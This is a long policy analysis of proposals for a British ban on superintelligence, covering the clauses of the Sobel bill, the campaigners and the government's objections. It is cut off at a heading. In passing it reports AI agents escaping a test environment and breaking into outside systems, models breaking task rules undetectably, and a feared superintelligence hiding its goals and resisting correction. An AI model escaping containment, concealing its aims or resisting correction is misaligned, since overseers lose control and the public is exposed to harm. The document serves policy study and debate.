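# Should the British government seek a ban on superintelligence while other states compete to build it?

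## What is being asked of the British government

In early December 2026, the British government faced the question of whether to declare support for a ban on superintelligence while the United States and China kept competing for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability across most kinds of thinking. At the start of the year, the House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, still described it as hypothetical, and supporters of a ban hoped to get one in place before superintelligence existed. They had put a bill before the House of Commons that would outlaw developing superintelligence in Britain and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Ministers declined to back the bill in September.

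On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point", after which it might improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants other countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and he hopes to settle the terms in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. His announcement did not include a ban. Even this milder aim conflicts with American policy, since Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). Burnham and the campaigners now describe the danger in rather similar terms, but they disagree about whether Britain should name a kind of system that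 nobody may build.

Burnham was passing on advice from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models with developers' voluntary participation. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the institute told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also said it was highly uncertain about where the present course leads.

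Scientists who expect a superintelligence to escape control mostly argue that developers will specify its goals imperfectly and it will pursue something they never intended. If it is cleverer than its supervisors, they argue, it can hide this and resist correction. Doubters reply that nobody knows how fast the necessary abilities will develop or whether AI systems would use them. Some, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think that superintelligence is a long way off and that today's language models will not lead to it. If he is right, a ban is less urgent, but it would also sacrifice less. The worry has become less abstract since several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, acted outside their developers' limits. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the bill, called one of these incidents an "early warning shot" in PoliticsHome's *Britain should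 lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

### What would count as a ban

People who agree that superintelligence should be illegal do not always define it the same way. The best-known petition against it, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The petition's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), instead refers to "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that developers would presumably reach sooner.

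ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the British draft that Sobel took up, counts a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition makes no comparison with human minds, so the bill might cover a system that is extremely good at hacking and manipulation but unexceptional at everything else, even though such a system would fall well short of the petition's standard.

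Neither definition is meant to cover software that beats humans at only one job. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, made this distinction in a Lords debate in January 2026 (official record, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). His example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. AlphaFold was made by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which is based in Britain and is probably the leading developer that a British ban would affect most directly. Campaigners say they want more tools like AlphaFold. It is harder to say whether a law could allow such tools while stopping general systems, since the same laboratories build both.

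Four kinds of restraint also get mixed up in this debate, and they ask quite different things of a government.

- A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. The Sobel bill is one, with prison among its penalties.
- A moratorium is an agreed halt, for a period or until stated conditions are met. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the January debate by asking what plans the government had to propose an international one.
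- A pause is shorter, and a single developer can decide on it alone. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, said that his company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.
- Ordinary regulation lets the work continue under rules. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI bill of this sort in September 2026, as The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reported.

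Britain has no law specific to AI, so even the last of these would be new. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding regulation on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not yet introduced a bill to do so.

People disagree about where the lines between these categories fall, sometimes even when they are on the same side. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed the petition, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures for a dangerous technology. He is right that the petition leaves a way for development to resume, but until someone can meet the conditions, a conditional ban forbids the same work as a permanent one. The categories also blur in the United States, where Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes one member of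 Congress asking for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban all at once.

### Who is asking

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, a date fixed by Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and set two conditions for lifting it:

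1. broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and
2. strong public buy-in.

More than 71,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a parallel petition. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. They also include people with very different politics, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

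Some of that breadth surely comes from the demand's brevity. It is one sentence long and names no country that should act first, no body to enforce the ban and no judge of whether the conditions have been met. The first condition, scientific consensus, is especially awkward because the demand doesn't specify how many dissenters would rule out a consensus. Hinton and LeCun have looked at the same technology for years and still disagree about how near the danger is. On the second condition, public support, the institute published a poll alongside the petition. In it, 64% of respondents said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll is weak evidence of what British voters would accept, because the respondents were Americans and the campaign commissioned it.

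In Britain most of the pressure comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants superintelligence banned and began briefing parliamentarians in late 2024. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About three staff members held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed afterwards. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and the count also comes from ControlAI. But ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so the total is not very hard to check. In July Sobel put the total at over 125.

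The content of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* matters more than the number of politicians who signed it. In a few sentences, signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to deliver the "binding regulation" it has already promised. They do not ask for a ban. An MP could sign the statement, hold the government to its manifesto and vote against the Sobel bill without contradicting herself. The 125 signatures are therefore not 125 votes for prohibition, though news reports and campaigners sometimes cite the figure in a way that suggests they are. The number is also small relative to Parliament. The Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, have signed.

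A letter to Burnham dated 11 September 2026 is better evidence of support for an actual ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They asked the Prime Minister to support the Sobel bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. Several of them, including Butler and the Labour MP John McDonnell, also appear on ControlAI's list, so adding the two totals would count some people twice. It looks as though some people on that list moved from a weaker request to a stronger one.

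Sobel had presented the bill three days earlier under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. It is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an account of the proposal by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and a bill without its support tends to run out of time. Sobel seems to know this. He wrote in July that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but that it would force the government to reckon with the threat.

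### Four positions the government could take

A government that accepts there is a danger could still take several public positions. Four of them cover most of what British politicians have proposed.

1. Take no position on prohibition and work on other measures.
2. Make a conditional commitment, a promise to stop development at home that binds only if named others stop too.
3. Call for an international ban without passing a domestic one.
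4. Ban development at home first, then try to bring other countries along.

Burnham's announcement of 30 November is closest to the first. There is a diplomatic case for staying there. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September he was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, and a broker who has already declared for one outcome may find it harder to persuade everyone to take part. Others would stay silent because they think a ban cannot work. In the January debate Lord Tarassenko said, after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Trump's administration would be more likely to obstruct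 it than to help. Her objection could lapse with a change of president, but Tarassenko's would hold until someone found a way to check what is happening inside a data centre. A few people oppose the idea outright. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, from Labour's own benches, hoped to hear that ministers had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.

The conditional commitment has a loose precedent in the industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, and Lord Hunt urged the government to take him at his word. Such a promise appeals to a state because it requires almost nothing until rivals move. That is also its weakness, because if every party makes the same promise and waits, nobody stops. A vague pledge to act when "others" do also makes it easy to say that the moment has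 not come. To be worth much, the promise would have to specify who the others are, what they must do and how Britain would know they had done it. Parliament could even pass a ban that takes effect only once those conditions are met, which would give the promise some legal force.

Calling for an international ban goes further, because it would publicly commit Britain to the goal whatever its rivals said. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, argued in the same debate that a moratorium and binding international regulation were the only hope, though he expected them to be hard to agree and harder to enforce. Lord Hunt pointed out that countries had signed a landmark nuclear treaty in the 1980s, during the Cold War. British laboratories could keep working while diplomats negotiated, so Britain would give up nothing in advance. Other governments might fairly ask why Britain had not yet done at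 home what it wanted from them. But states often keep what they hope to trade away in a negotiation, and few people regard that as hypocrisy.

The fourth position, which Sobel and the signatories of the September letter favour, is that Britain should prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, sets this out most plainly in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour parliamentarian proposes that AISI enforce the domestic ban. Browne's main argument is that no state has an interest in anyone building a machine that no one can control. If he is right, Britain would be giving up something it should not want.

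Browne also worries about a superintelligence built by "any actor, inside or outside the UK", but a British statute would cover only actors inside the UK. He accepts that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. The case for going first therefore depends a great deal on how other governments would respond, and on whether the laboratories would stay in Britain and obey the ban or continue the same work elsewhere.

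## How the proposed British ban would work

The Sobel bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain, but most of its 42 clauses concern work that developers do long before they reach that point. The reasoning is that once somebody has built a system that can overpower the state, prosecuting them will not help much, so the law has to stop them while they are still improving the abilities that would make such a system possible. ControlAI wrote the text with drafting support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published the bill on 7 September 2026, the day before Sobel went to the Commons (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

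### What MPs have received so far

MPs have formally received much less than the 42 clauses. According to Parallel Parliament, a backbencher who uses the Ten Minute Rule has to supply a title and a short summary but may not have tabled a full text. Parliament lists Sobel's bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security" that appears in ControlAI's title. The summary that Stan quoted matches the opening of ControlAI's draft, and the definition that Pinsent Masons quoted differs from ControlAI's only in using a singular where the draft has a plural. Sobel has given no sign of wanting something different, but he could still change any of the wording.

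The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills. A Friday sitting lasts five hours and MPs often reach only the first few bills, so this one almost certainly got no debate. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open what Davies (2026) describes as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. That description would be wrong if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill. A bill can pass second reading without a debate if no MP objects, but ministers oppose this one.

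Lawyers had expected this outcome in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, which called the bill arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in Britain to date but unlikely to progress much further. The draft is still worth reading closely, because it shows in detail what a British ban might look like, and ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws.

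### Defining superintelligence by the damage it could do

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by its possible effects. The damage to national security must be "serious" and must come from a system's ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces or another listed authority. Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which covers almost every modern model.

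The government told the Lords in January that people still dispute what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Clause 3's definition has the advantage that Parliament would not have to settle these disputes, or choose a set of intelligence tests that developers could argue about or design around. The disadvantage is that developers cannot measure what the law would forbid, because no benchmark exists for whether a system could overpower the army.

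Sobel and ControlAI used a narrower definition in May 2026, when they proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a separate cyber security bill so that ministers could shut down data centres in an emergency. Under that amendment, a superintelligence had to be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Clause 3 does not require autonomy, so a very powerful hacking system that obeys its owner might count. The American bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar is broader in another way, since it also covers systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office.

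Events in 2026 have made it less clear than the drafters may have intended whether clause 3 already covers existing systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. Davies reports that AI agents have also breached government systems in Australia and the United States.

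A prosecutor could argue that a system with these abilities, if aimed at the Ministry of Defence, would "circumvent" the British authorities and do serious damage. The defence would reply that breaking into a network falls far short of rendering a government ineffective. On a natural reading, the defence probably has the stronger argument, at least for now. But it takes little to "circumvent" an authority (a burglar who avoids a patrol has circumvented the police), and the draft doesn't define serious damage. A system could also become illegal without any change to the model if the state's cyber defences got worse. Under clause 9, anyone who intentionally kept operating it would then be committing an offence.

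In the Commons speech that Pinsent Masons quoted, Sobel described something much more extreme, an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". Clause 3 includes none of those abilities. Adding even one would exclude most of today's doubtful cases from the definition, though it would also give developers something to argue about in court.

### Compute, skills and accelerants

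Because nobody can measure superintelligence directly, much of the practical effect of ControlAI's draft bill comes from its controls on "precursors". The draft lists three kinds, with stricter controls on each successive kind.

- **Resources (clause 4).** The Home Secretary must list compute, meaning the capacity of chips that are mainly for AI work. The draft has no cap on it. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary can designate large suppliers, who must then record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, for what. Every supplier must report a suspicion that a customer is breaking the law, rather as banks must report suspected money laundering.
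- **Skills (clause 5).** These are abilities of an AI system that suggest superintelligence is getting closer. The Home Secretary must list four of them: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons or armed drones. A system has a skill only if it can use it independently, with no meaningful human direction. Developers must take precautions against improving these skills.
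- **Accelerants (clause 6).** These are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing, training or testing other AI systems. Clause 14 makes pursuing it a crime in itself.

The last of these is close to the self-improving AI that Burnham warned about in the statement from the Prime Minister's Office. He proposes an international agreement, whereas the Sobel bill would make pursuing such systems in Britain a crime that could carry a life sentence.

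However, the clause has a gap. AI research counts as automated only if the system shapes the goals or methods of the work and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore avoid the definition by having an employee click "approve" at each stage. The proposal's rule on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rule on automated research does not. The exclusion may matter more for research, because a person can hardly assess a plan that an AI system wrote faster than anyone can read it.

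### Offences and penalties

Clause 7 contains the main offence. Prosecutors could prove it by showing either that someone intentionally did work designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, or that someone acted with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Facilitation includes any work designed to materially improve a listed skill. Defendants charged with acting intentionally could not defend themselves by citing the benefits they hoped for or their compliance with a voluntary safety code.

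| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development (clause 7) | Intent, or reckless disregard for the risk | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence (clause 9) | Intent | The same |
| Automated AI research (clause 14) | Intent | The same |
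| Failing to take the required precautions (clause 13) | A failure without reasonable excuse | A fine that the Home Secretary sets by regulation |
| Concealing information (clause 19) | An intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Disobeying inspectors, notices or emergency directions (clause 30) | A failure without reasonable excuse, or deliberate obstruction | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

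For any company with a turnover above £180 million, the percentage-based fine is the larger of the two. If the offence continues, a court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of the model, its training data, the code and the hardware, and must normally order that they be destroyed. Losing them could harm a large developer more than the fine.

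Under clause 22, anyone partly responsible for a company's offence, including an employee, would also commit it. They would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about the offence and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who suspected something and kept working could therefore be convicted, although judges would have to consider the person's seniority when sentencing. Clauses 23 and 24 would reduce this risk a little by requiring the Home Secretary to set up schemes that protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents.

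English law already has remedies for harm that AI causes. Laura Gallagher, a disputes lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed to work by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which found that businesses could be liable under private law in various circumstances for harm they did not intend. But a victim normally has to suffer a loss before suing. Under the Sobel bill, a developer could face prison before any harm occurred. If the danger is as large as the campaigners say, punishment after the harm would come too late to do any good.

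### A London laboratory trains a coding model

Suppose a laboratory in London trains a new model to write software. The laboratory's previous model could break into 2 of 20 practice networks without human help, and the new one can break into 9. Nobody tried to improve its hacking, but a model that understands code better also tends to find more flaws in it.

Clause 5 covers skills that the Home Secretary lists in regulations, which would include breaking into networks independently. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the draft sets no deadline for the regulations. Until they were made, this part of the ban would not apply to anything.

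Under clause 13, the laboratory would have had to filter hacking material out of its training data and make sure that the training did not reward hacking. It would also have had to identify and manage other abilities, such as coding, that could spill over into a listed skill. If it did all this and the hacking improved anyway, it would not have broken clause 13, because the offence is failing to take the precautions.

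A charge of intent under clause 7 would probably fail, since the laboratory designed its training to improve coding. The charge might succeed against a company that trains a model to break into networks so that customers can fix the weaknesses, because that training is designed to improve a listed skill and its good purpose is not a defence.

This leaves recklessness, which clause 8 makes much easier to prove. Prosecutors normally have to prove that a defendant ran a substantial risk, but here the law presumes one because the laboratory's work led to a material improvement in a listed skill. They must still prove that the laboratory failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

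1. If the laboratory took every precaution, noticed the jump and halted the training, it should be safe.
2. If it ignored the required precautions and this contributed to the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary, and its managers could face life in prison.
3. If it took the precautions, saw the jump, and released the model anyway with monitoring and a restricted list of customers, it would be in real difficulty. The court must consider whether it acted on its test results. It must also disregard extra safeguards to the extent that they were meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence and not to prevent one.

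The third laboratory is behaving much as cautious developers do today. In each of these cases, it would be enough for prosecutors to prove that the laboratory had facilitated the development of a future superintelligence. They would not have to prove that the model was a superintelligence or was about to become one.

The presumption of substantial risk is perhaps the most legally vulnerable part of the draft. The rule about missed precautions allows for contrary evidence, but this presumption has no such wording, so a court might treat it as conclusive. Judges would probably resist that reading, since the Human Rights Act protects the presumption of innocence. The drafters could reply that without some presumption, a jury would have to decide how likely a model was to lead to something nobody has ever built, using evidence held mostly by the defendant. They could add that the presumption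 covers only the existence of a risk, so prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness. These are fair arguments for having a presumption, but they do not explain why the laboratory should be unable to rebut it.

### Does the ban reach ordinary AI development?

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban "is not about AI in general" and described superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity. The draft does leave many uses of AI alone. A model that reads medical scans or translates documents has none of the four skills, and neither does AlphaFold.

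Each new generation of general models usually writes better code, reasons better and works longer without help, so it will probably hack better too unless the precautions work very well. Clauses 8 and 13 would therefore cover most ordinary frontier training in Britain. That training would be lawful only for developers who could show that they had taken the right precautions and responded properly to any improvement.

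How strict this would be depends mostly on the Home Secretary, who could nearly stop frontier training in Britain or change very little, depending on how cautious they are. Before setting the precautions, the minister must publish evidence that they are adequate and restrict no more than the threat requires. The burden on a developer must also be proportionate to the risk. Under clause 39, the precautions would become law unless either House voted to reject them, which seems rather light scrutiny for a decision that might settle an industry's future.

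The ban also covers defence work. Parts 2 and 3 bind the Crown, which in practice means the government, and contain no exemption for the armed forces or the intelligence services. The dangerous technologies in clause 5 include weapons and unmanned vehicles, autonomous or remotely operated. A military programme to build an AI system that can by itself design drones or break into enemy networks would be deliberately improving a listed skill. Even AISI might need to be careful, because researchers sometimes have to train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become.

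The case for binding the state is that, if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference whether a company or an army builds it. Miotti has promised American legislators that ControlAI's draft for them would let defence work on other kinds of AI continue, but the British text has nothing equivalent. Part 4, which contains the enforcement powers, does not expressly bind the Crown, so under the usual rule of British law inspectors would probably have no right to enter a military laboratory. The government would then be subject to the prohibition but largely free from inspection.

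### Inspectors and emergency powers

Private laboratories would have much less freedom. Clause 25 of ControlAI's draft would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems themselves. Inspectors could also forbid the laboratory to watch the tests or keep detailed results, presumably so that it could not train its next model to pass them. This is a sensible precaution, but inspectors could still miss a skill or misjudge its strength. As Mondaq notes, AISI's research suggests that more capable models may break the rules of a task in ways that are harder to detect.

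Clause 26 would allow the Home Secretary to order a laboratory to suspend work if the minister reasonably believed that it had broken the law or was likely to, and that this carried a risk of contributing to superintelligence. Clause 29 would allow the Home Secretary to order a company to stop even if it had done nothing wrong, when a listed skill reached or approached a level that posed a material risk to national security. An order would last up to six months, and the minister could renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

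The kill switch amendment would have let data centre operators challenge a shutdown in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Sobel draft has no appeal against an emergency direction, so a company would have to seek judicial review, in which judges mostly consider whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was correct. Since an emergency direction could close a laboratory for six months, it would be fairer to allow a quick appeal, which could be heard after the shutdown to avoid delaying it.

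The Home Secretary could hand enforcement to a public body, and AISI is the obvious candidate. It has the expertise, but developers now cooperate with it voluntarily and might become less open if its findings could help convict them.

Some of the enforcement provisions also contain plain mistakes. Clause 20 is supposed to fine developers who ignore the required precautions, but it refers to subsection 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to keep reviewing the case for those precautions, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence. Clause 18 refers to a subsection of clause 14 that does not exist. Officials or a committee of MPs could correct such errors quickly, and they have little bearing on whether a ban is wise. They would matter if the text became law uncorrected, because a company facing a fine of 10% of its turnover would certainly hire lawyers who noticed them.

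### Work outside Britain

Under clause 38, an offence occurs only where someone carries out the relevant activity in the United Kingdom. Doing a substantial part of the technical work there is enough, so the clause covers researchers in London who design a training run for computers in Texas. An American parent company that directs work in London can also commit the offence. It is less clear whether a London board commits an offence by merely approving a project that foreign staff carry out abroad. The draft has no offence for activities "wholly outside" Britain, but a court might regard the board's approval as a part of the activity that took place inside.

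A company could avoid the ban altogether by moving both its researchers and its decision-making out of the country. British customers could also keep buying models trained abroad, because the precautions apply to developers of AI systems, not users. For example, a hospital or bank might lawfully rent an American model with the same improvement in hacking that would have put a London laboratory at risk of prosecution. Operating the model in Britain would be a crime only if it met the full definition in clause 3. The Home Secretary could still issue an emergency direction to whoever was operating it in Britain, but that would not stop its foreign developer from improving it.

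### The duty to seek a treaty, and the missing way out

Clause 32 of ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty, which should include inspections, enforcement and measures to persuade other states to join. Clause 33 would require the government to convene or co-convene at least two international meetings of ministers a year. The only group it names that Britain must talk to is the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain would include China only if the Home Secretary thought it appropriate, even though the campaign is for a worldwide ban.

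The government's duty is also only to seek an agreement, not to get one, and judges would be reluctant to tell a minister how to negotiate. Parliament would have to apply the pressure itself, using the yearly report that clause 35 requires on the talks. In case all this fails, clause 34 would require the government to prepare plans for a superintelligence emerging in Britain or abroad, covering the armed forces, the police and essential services, and to rehearse them every six months. These plans might be worth having even without a ban.

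The ban would apply in Britain three months after royal assent, whether or not the United States, China or anyone else had agreed to stop, and it would remain if the negotiations collapsed. Miotti's argument, much like Lord Browne's, implies that waiting for rivals would be a mistake, because a British superintelligence would not protect Britain from a Chinese one. He also rejects proposals from American AI executives to "pace" development, because he thinks slowing down does nothing to remove the threat. His argument is a good reason not to build a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to restrict the lesser systems that the precursor rules cover, because some of those could help Britain defend itself against what other countries build.

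Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the draft has no condition for lifting the ban. One possible defence is that Parliament can repeal any Act when it likes, and that a formal condition would give companies something to lobby for. But the draft requires the Home Secretary to review the case for the precautions at least every six months, and it sets no date by which Parliament must reconsider the ban itself.

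## What the government says and what it offers instead

Labour's ministers have not yet kept the party's 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI models. They have defended leaving development alone by arguing that a ban is premature, that other safeguards will be enough, or that Britain protects itself best by being good at AI. They don't usually argue that superintelligence would be safe.

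The government was also wary of international commitments. In February 2025 about sixty countries signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but Britain did not. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too lightly with national security. That is a reasonable objection to a vague text, but Britain's own proposals now have to meet the same standard.

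### The minister's answer in January 2026

Before Burnham became Prime Minister, the government made its case most fully in the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium. According to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister wanted Britain to seek a moratorium or a prohibition. The other five thought it unworkable, opposed it or would not accept a one-sided version. The peers had chosen to attend, and two thanked ControlAI for its help, so the split is weak evidence of opinion in the House as a whole.

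Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister for business and technology, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said the government was prepared to take further action on AI but that she could not speculate about legislation. Most of her speech described what the government was already doing, and it contained three arguments for continuing: existing regulators can handle most AI, AISI provides the evidence ministers need, and being competitive in AI keeps the country safe. All three rested on a more general point about how little anyone knows.

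### Nobody knows what is coming

The government had complained in the Lords that month that people dispute what superintelligence means. Lloyd said instead that nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. The two objections need different answers, because Parliament can settle the first by choosing a definition, but doing so would not make AI's development easier to predict.

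The complaint about definitions is the weaker of the two. During the debate, Lord Tarassenko offered a definition from a Google DeepMind paper that ranks AI systems on five levels, the highest of which outperforms all humans. ControlAI has since drafted another. Both definitions have problems, but Parliament has passed laws on terrorism without everyone agreeing on how to define it.

Uncertainty about the future is a better reason to hesitate, since a badly aimed ban could forbid harmless work and allow dangerous work. Lord Hunt replied that Britain has legislated early before, a point he credited to the Conservative peer Baroness Harding. Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Harding also thought the settled rules had helped British embryology compete.

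The comparison with the 14-day limit on embryo research shows that a country can set a limit before scientists reach it. It is less helpful in deciding where to set a limit on AI, because there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence, as there is to measure an embryo's age.

It has become harder for the government to argue that Britain must wait until the experts are sure, because in November Burnham called for an international agreement based on advice that AISI itself described as highly uncertain. He could still fairly argue that a crime with a life sentence needs firmer evidence than a diplomatic initiative does.

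### Existing regulators can handle it

Lloyd told the Lords that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, because they understand their own sectors best. For example, the data protection regulator had issued guidance on AI, and the Financial Conduct Authority was reviewing how AI might change financial services. This approach is sensible for much of AI, because a program that reads scans and one that approves loans can go wrong in different ways. Tarassenko, who wanted new rules for general systems, welcomed it for narrow ones.

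Regulating AI sector by sector suits superintelligence badly, because a system could become dangerous before it has any users. OpenAI's models were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no health or finance regulator would have had a reason to be watching. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI has since told Burnham that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A regulator that examines AI only when a hospital or bank buys it would learn about such models late or not at all. In the debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones also argued that once a system is cleverer than the people regulating it, they can't control it by supervising its uses one sector at a time.

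Some peers doubted that the regulators could handle even today's AI systems. Lord Stevenson, who did not want the government to suppress superintelligence, said that Ofcom, the communications regulator, was already struggling with its online safety duties. He added that the forum in which Ofcom and three other regulators coordinate their digital work has no statutory backing and cannot make them cooperate.

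The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a similar view on 14 September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. The committee had heard about AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public without consent. It also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often have less money and less chance of spotting a fault.

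The committee was writing about existing AI systems and existing rights, so its findings are not evidence for banning superintelligence. They do count against relying on the current regulators. If those regulators leave gaps in dealing with a biased program in a prison, it is hard to be confident that they would manage a far more capable system.

### AISI provides the evidence

The minister had better evidence for her praise of AISI. By January it had tested more than 30 models, and developers had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. It was also distributing £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and had begun to coordinate an international network for the science of testing. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs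 a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with attracting skilled people to government for less than companies pay.

But AISI can test only what developers let it see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and describe its access to unreleased models as under threat. Tarassenko asked the government to consult on giving AISI that power. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has to consider how they will react to unfavourable findings.

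Another difficulty with treating AISI as an alternative to legislation is that its evidence is useful to the government only if the government can act on it. If AISI tested a model next month and concluded that its developer was close to losing control of it, AISI could warn the developer and ministers, but it would have no authority to stop the training. Ministers could ask the company to stop, and it might well agree, but the decision would be the company's.

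### Leading in AI is a form of protection

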